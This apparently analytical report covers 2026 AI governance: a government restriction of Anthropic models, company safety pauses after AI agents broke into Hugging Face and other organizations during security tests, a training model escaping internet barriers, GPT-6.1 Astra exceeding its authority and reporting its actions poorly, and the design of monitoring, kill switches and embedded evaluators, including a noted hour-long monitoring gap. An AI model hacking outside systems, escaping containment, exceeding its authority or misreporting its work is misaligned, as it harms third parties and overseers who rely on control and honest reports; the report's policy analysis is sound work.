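Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August the administration showed companies a draft of the review procedure but did not release it publicly. The procedure reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that neither term was clearly defined, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Smaller developers worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

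A standing, voluntary procedure for testing models emerged, but there was still no public rule on when the Commerce Department could withdraw a model already on sale, what evidence it would need, or how a company could get the decision reviewed.

### The two decisions compared

| Test | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Before any general release | Three days after launch, with under 90 minutes to comply |
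| Evidence | A long public report, mostly from the company's own tests | No published findings |
| Notice | Public announcement, before customers depended on the model | None for customers; Sacks says officials first asked Anthropic to act |
| Appeal | None for organizations left out | A licence application or a lawsuit, neither of which produced a public ruling |
| Cost | Two months of possible sales, plus free use for defenders | Nearly three weeks without Fable 5, and two weeks without Mythos 5 even for approved users |

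Anthropic did better than the government on evidence and notice, but it had the easier task. Nobody had built a business on Mythos Preview, so withholding it disrupted nothing. By June, customers were using Fable 5 in their work and defenders in allied countries were relying on Mythos 5. The government's order disrupted their work, and they had no part in the decision. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of what its decision cost.

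Anthropic's method also applies only to Anthropic. If a less careful company had finished a similar model in April, it could have sold the model to anyone, and only a government could have stopped the sale.

One argument for the June order is speed. The Commerce Department acted on the same day that it contacted the company, which neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general could easily have done. If the next jailbreak lets criminals shut down hospitals, a few days could matter a lot. The company will also always have a financial reason to call the problem minor, so someone else should be able to decide.

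Critics reply that Commerce was fast partly because it skipped the steps that protect people from a mistaken or malicious order. One official shut off Anthropic's best product through a private letter, on evidence that its customers could not see. The government had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier, and Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The request to OpenAI two weeks later gives his denial some support, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Nothing public proves that the government was retaliating, but it could not show otherwise because it published no findings.

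Few of the critics opposed the government having this power. Amodei had argued in an essay days before the order that officials should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

Such a procedure can be quick. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The judge must give reasons, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Commerce's order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and Lutnick alone decided when it ended.

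## July to December 2026: what companies delayed after their agents broke into outside systems

Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July. By the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each had reasons to hold models back. But both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither could risk falling far behind the other. Their next decisions are the best evidence so far on whether AI companies delay profitable products for safety.

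In mid-July Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organizations, which it did not name. The models were taking security tests and went beyond their instructions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought OpenAI's agents had been pursuing a higher score rather than a longer-term scheme.

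### What stopped and what went on

The table lists the pauses and delays that companies attributed to safety or security and that became public by December. OpenAI used "we" in its announcements, so the table can usually name only the company as the decision-maker.

| Company | What stopped | Who decided | Stated reason | Length | Released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI | Securing its research systems after the Hugging Face attack | From July; many Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August | Existing models stayed on sale |
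| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for customers | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks | Existing models stayed on sale |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | More evidence of safe behaviour needed first | Until 28 August | Existing models stayed on sale |
| OpenAI | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | OpenAI | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Several weeks, until 3 September | Existing models stayed on sale |
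| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | A model in training got onto the internet on 20 September | 11 days | GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | The model did not keep reliably within its authority | Never released; a successor came seven weeks later | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Anthropic | Two incidents reported in July | Several weeks | New versions of Fable and Mythos followed in September |
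| Anthropic | Some tests that gave models internet access | Anthropic | Stricter rules for testing | Temporary | Updates to Claude continued |
| Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Anthropic; Dario Amodei announced it | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Existing models stayed on sale |
| Anthropic | General release of at least some new frontier models | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Weak safeguards against misuse | No end date reported | Fable 5.2 had come out earlier that autumn |
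| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to do AI research | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Keeping people involved in AI development | 14 days for each model | Safety research is exempt |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Meta | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | No publicly known safety delay | | | | Four Gemini 4 models |
| xAI | No publicly known safety delay | | | | |

On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test, and on 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Also in September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

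### GPT-6 Astra

After the July attack, OpenAI first repaired its research systems. It stopped running frontier models there if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one and let each resume once it was safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to sell. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that this work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

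By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that Astra, an unfinished model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which called for safeguards even during development. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the administration had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 only six weeks earlier, so the company may have preferred to announce its own limits before anyone asked for them.

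OpenAI spent much of the delay improving its monitoring. Before July, it had concentrated on the training runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools. It now required detectors to check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which had to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. In the most serious cases, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. An agent could therefore keep going for as long as an hour after concerning activity surfaced. That is a long time for software that can hack, but the new system was a big improvement on leaving some runs unmonitored.

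OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was "Critical". Given the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

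The company offered two main results in support:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 such attempts, 85 would have got past Astra's own refusals and 410 past Sol's. Separate filters might then have stopped some of them.
- OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did.

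The second result is impressive, but OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted the test. The test also measured a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about and had been training against.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September and planned to release it to other paying customers later, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. It warned everyone else that the model's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

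OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its most valuable products and accepted that its flagship would annoy some customers. Outsiders can't say exactly how long it delayed the release, because it had never announced a date. They know only that Astra went on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 20 September, 17 days after that launch, a research model that OpenAI was training got past barriers meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's later account. In mid-November, however, Bloomberg reported that the training had resumed "only recently". Both accounts could be right if some jobs restarted much later than others, as they had in August.

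OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening these barriers. It deserves some credit for stopping again, but the second escape is a reason to be cautious about its September assurances.

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behaviour. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it is also more likely to look for ways around restrictions that were imposed for good reason. OpenAI also disliked how the model reported its actions to users.

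Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Some of the changes are known:

- OpenAI had cut the models it was training off from the live internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).
- It had introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built one of its own.
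- It had widened its monitoring of users and tightened its filters against dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

None of these changes shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than 6.1 at staying within its authority, which was the reason OpenAI gave for the delay. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders during training, but customers use the finished model on the live internet. GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than 6.1 in at least one respect, because it was OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It also reached "Critical" for hacking.

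OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra good enough to release. Altman or his delegate had the formal power to decide, and the Safety and Security Committee could have halted the launch. Press reports of the launch mention no outside body that approved it. The day before, OpenAI had announced that staff from four independent organizations would begin assessing its safety work from inside the company, but their reports would come too late to help anyone judge the model before it went on sale.

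The day after the launch, OpenAI published its account of how it reviews models. It said it was introducing safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also said it now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it expected these changes to slow its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, went further in principle, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, though it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". This is a promise about procedure that doesn't yet specify how strong the evidence must be or who would reject a weak case.

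OpenAI visibly lost ground to competitors during the wait. While it had only the September model to offer, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores after the new launch of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which left OpenAI second after a seven-week wait. The delay can't be blamed for all of that, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

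Meanwhile, OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation, and introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page. The new Astra did better than the September version on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Some customers may have been happier than if the company had released GPT-6.1 on time.

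### Anthropic's six weeks

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. One of those incidents involved Mythos 5 during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that ends a task if the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

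The November delay was different because Anthropic said no incident had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The company would use the six-week delay to improve the model's alignment and set up new computing systems that make its weights harder to steal. It was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic would wait longer if progress by January wasn't good enough.

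Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had also recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

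Press accounts of the essay differ on whether Anthropic had also stopped releasing models. A CNN report carried by Scripps News described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and Freedom Bunker added that it would last until Anthropic was better at flagging misuse. Entrepreneur wrote only that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, covered the training delay but didn't mention a release pause.

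These reports support the conclusion that Anthropic was keeping at least some new frontier models from the general public because it couldn't yet stop people from misusing them. They don't establish that it had stopped every release. Anthropic had updated both Fable and Mythos during the autumn, and on 24 November, six days before the essay, Exame (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general suspension. During a pause in general release, Anthropic could also still give a model to chosen customers, as it had done with Mythos Preview.

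For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody inside the company may use it for research on future models, except for safety work. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model before they use it to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker reported this as a rule already in force, while Entrepreneur described a plan to experiment with one.

A two-week wait matters more when new models follow one another quickly. If a new generation takes six months, the wait adds less than 8 percent to the cycle. If AI does so much of the research that a generation takes four weeks, the wait adds 50 percent. The rule slows Anthropic only a little today, but it would slow the company much more in the situation the rule is meant for, which is also when the company would be most tempted to drop it.

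### What a week of waiting costs

In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) near $70 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new flagship model would raise revenue by 10 percent, a week's delay would defer about $135 million, and the seven weeks between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra would defer about $940 million. The 10 percent is hypothetical, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

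The company may lose that money or only receive it later, depending on what happens next. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have been OpenAI's best model for 26 weeks and earned an extra $3.5 billion.

- If its successor arrives on the original date anyway, a seven-week delay leaves only 19 weeks of sales, and OpenAI loses the full $940 million.
- If the successor also slips by seven weeks, OpenAI still gets its 26 weeks of sales, only later. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the wait costs about $47 million on this model, with a similar cost on every later model that slips.

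The first case is closer to the truth if rivals' next models determine when this one seems outdated, because delaying its release wouldn't change that date. Both figures are revenue, part of which OpenAI would have spent on the computers that run the model.

The calculation leaves out several costs that may be larger. If customers who bring in 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue left for a year because of the delay, that would cost $700 million, more than five weeks of deferred sales. Researchers who want to work on the best model may leave as well. Safeguards also cost money, and that expense continues after a delay ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the work it monitored, so every $1 billion of monitored computing needs about another $200 million.

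Companies also have to pay for their computers during a delay. The computing contracts that Anthropic disclosed before its listing cost an average of about $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic could use most of those machines for other research or to serve customers during the delay, but it had not rented all of them for those purposes.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. A lower share price is the cost of delay that people mention most often, and this was the only case where anyone could observe the market's response. One day's price proves little about why the shares rose, but it is hard to describe the announcement as a financial sacrifice by shareholders.

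Waiting can also be the profitable choice. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Suppose another serious attack by its agents would reduce that by a tenth, or $125 billion. A delay that cost $940 million would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an attack by about 0.75 percentage points. A board that cared only about money might well have made the same decision, so we can't infer from the delays alone how much these companies would give up for safety.

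### Other reasons to wait

*Security repairs* explain most of what happened in August. OpenAI couldn't responsibly run its strongest models in systems that similar models had just broken out of until those systems were repaired. That is a safety reason, but it leaves a company little choice. Anthropic's reasons for planning to protect its weights are more mixed, since their theft would endanger the public and also deprive the company of its most valuable property.

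Legal exposure probably mattered too. In November California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety in its culture. The suit came after the August and September pauses, so it can't have caused them, but OpenAI's lawyers could have expected something like it from the day of the attack. Directors also had to consider their duty of oversight, since after July nobody on either board could claim not to have been warned.

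*Scarce computing capacity* is a weaker explanation for the delays. Anthropic was short of computers in July, and postponing a big training run frees machines to serve paying customers. But OpenAI's pauses interrupted work already under way, and its new monitoring made the shortage worse. There is no public evidence that either company moved computers from paused training to serving customers. One guess is that Anthropic's new computing systems weren't ready in November, which would have made part of the six-week delay unavoidable.

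*Reputation* is harder to separate from safety. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry thought the summer pauses were a direct result of the letter. Nolan wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Amodei openly uses this kind of competition. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies will adopt the same practices.

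*Stock listings* gave both companies a reason to avoid another embarrassment. OpenAI put off its listing until 2027, so it had no offering to protect that autumn, but it still needed investors for its private round. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have been considering the delay while it was selling the shares. However, it had warned investors that it might make such decisions.

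OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and then reports badly on what it did. OpenAI's complaints about the model could have come from a product manager as well as a safety researcher, since quality and safety are hard to separate in an agent that works unsupervised.

Even so, GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of the three. OpenAI had a model ready to sell, Anthropic and Google were overtaking the company, and no official is publicly known to have ordered it to wait. OpenAI's own researchers objected, and their objections held up the release for seven weeks. The August pause was closer to an emergency repair. Anthropic's delay was more voluntary than either, but it concerned a model that didn't exist yet, and the company's shares rose.

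Amodei has claimed a longer record of such decisions. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Thezvi agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but thought that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

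### What companies don't announce

A company can win some praise by announcing that it held back a model, but it has no reason to disclose that it released one despite its testers' concerns. Suppose testers raise serious doubts about ten models in a year, and executives delay two and release eight. The public hears about two delays and sees eight ordinary launches, so it can't distinguish this company from one whose testers had doubts about only two models and were heeded both times.

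These incidents can go unnoticed or undisclosed. Google's model broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google disclosed it four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Until then, no customer or official could have asked whether Google should delay its next release because of the break-ins. Anthropic learned of its agents' break-ins only when it reviewed its test records. An attempt to break into a Canadian government website became public because Transluce, an outside research group, found it. Transluce thought the methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempt to them.

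Both companies also disclosed their summer training pauses only after they had begun or ended, so no outsider could check at the time what had stopped. The pauses varied in scope. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on models meant for customers, and smaller runs continued afterwards while the largest one waited. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that develops AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI made a related complaint that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

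OpenAI's outside assessors could eventually help find warnings that somebody overruled. They can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that their access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be the natural place to look for an overruled warning. Assessors at Apollo Research, one of the organizations, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no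 standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

Delaying public releases also does little to make the use of models inside the companies safer, and that is where the July trouble began. OpenAI found in later tests that the safeguards on its products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the agents that carried it out were running in a test without those safeguards. Keeping a model from customers does not help in such a case, because the version customers use has the safeguards.

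OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use them. Once a model has passed, employees can let it use the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at that point.

Withheld models are becoming more valuable to their owners. Exame, relaying Axios' interviews with more than two dozen people, reported that the companies' next models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than any model on sale, but harder to control. Employees thought some might never be released to the public. Exame also reported that a mathematician had used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof. A company with such a model can delay selling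 it for months and still use it every day to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

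## September to December 2026: proposals to share control between companies and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to begin and end their pauses in 2026. Many of the people who work on these models wanted a more dependable arrangement. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that these were tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary, so people could sign without believing that it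 already was.

In 2018 Google's staff had written against their employer over Project Maven, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this letter, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, which gave executives as much reason to sign as their staff had.

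### From an essay to a draft law

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

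He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He thought researchers now had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan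 within hours.

OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days earlier. On 21 September it also asked for international technical standards under American leadership, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Both companies wanted Congress to act, but Anthropic wanted officials to have much more power, and it asked for more as the year went on.

| Proposal | What the government could block | When |
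|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Nothing; federal testers would recommend safeguards | |
| Amodei's June essay | Deployment | Mandatory outside tests find unacceptable risks |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Release | An imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's November outline | Release, training and internal deployment | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that pass a set limit without matching safeguards |

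The June essay compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Under the October bill, the harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That threshold is high enough that, if Anthropic was right that Fable 5's weakness was minor, officials could not have used the bill to take the model off the market in June. They could not have used it to prevent the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI had not released the agents responsible.

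The November outline deals with that gap. Amodei published it on the 30th, together with the news of Anthropic's six-week delay, and his essay set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. They would also try to steal the weights, to test the company's security.
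3. Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones.
5. Companies could not keep increasing their models' abilities unless their safeguards kept up.

Amodei's proposal would let officials block a model only through a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's otherwise hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick followed no such public procedure when he cut off Fable 5. States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could owe damages for harm it caused, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

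The proposed 90-day wait is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic set for itself. If a new generation comes out every six months, the wait could lengthen the cycle by about half. An obvious reason for the difference is that every day Anthropic waits alone helps its competitors, whereas a law would make all American companies wait.

Some critics think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He also believes that companies can build them safely with enough care. Thezvi objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even Anthropic's best practices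 are "woefully inadequate". If thezvi is right, a slower pace only postpones the disaster, unless researchers find better safety methods in the extra time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. By early December both Anthropic and OpenAI had appointed embedded evaluators.

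| Evaluator | Company | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic, named by early October | Training, deployment and staff, with access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic had not settled standards for reporting when it named Accenture |
| METR, with six researchers | Anthropic, since mid-October | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't block |
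| Apollo Research, with six people for four months | OpenAI, under an agreement of 16 November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |

OpenAI signed similar agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

METR has the strongest terms. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

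OpenAI can't ask Apollo to delete a finding just because it is unfavourable. But according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers overruled a tester's warning in March. If no document records the warning and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Thezvi still welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators, though the evaluators got narrower access than Altman had promised.

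Employees may also be afraid to talk. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would lose their best source, the kind of insiders OpenAI's directors relied on in 2023.

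Another weakness is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a company with which they do other significant business. The objection seems right, because Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee by offending Anthropic.

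METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is looser than Accenture's, but a bank would not be allowed to have a similar one with its examiners.

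Six people also can't read everything that a company like Anthropic produces. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice behind them. AI evaluators don't have that practice yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model would behave outside it.

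None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. An evaluator can warn the company, and METR can also warn the public. A warning could make an executive hesitate, especially at a listed company, but only if it comes before the launch.

### The White House Accord

President Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk and Amodei. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies undertook to have:

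- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no legal force and no penalties, and each company picks its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

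The accord could still change something at the companies that had done the least. OpenAI already had a board committee, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were bringing in evaluators, while Meta and xAI have to create more from scratch. But Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes that elect their companies' directors, so each could replace the members of an "independent" committee at his company.

On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, officials and the six companies set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

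Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force met the companies on 3 December but has not announced any power to hold back a model.

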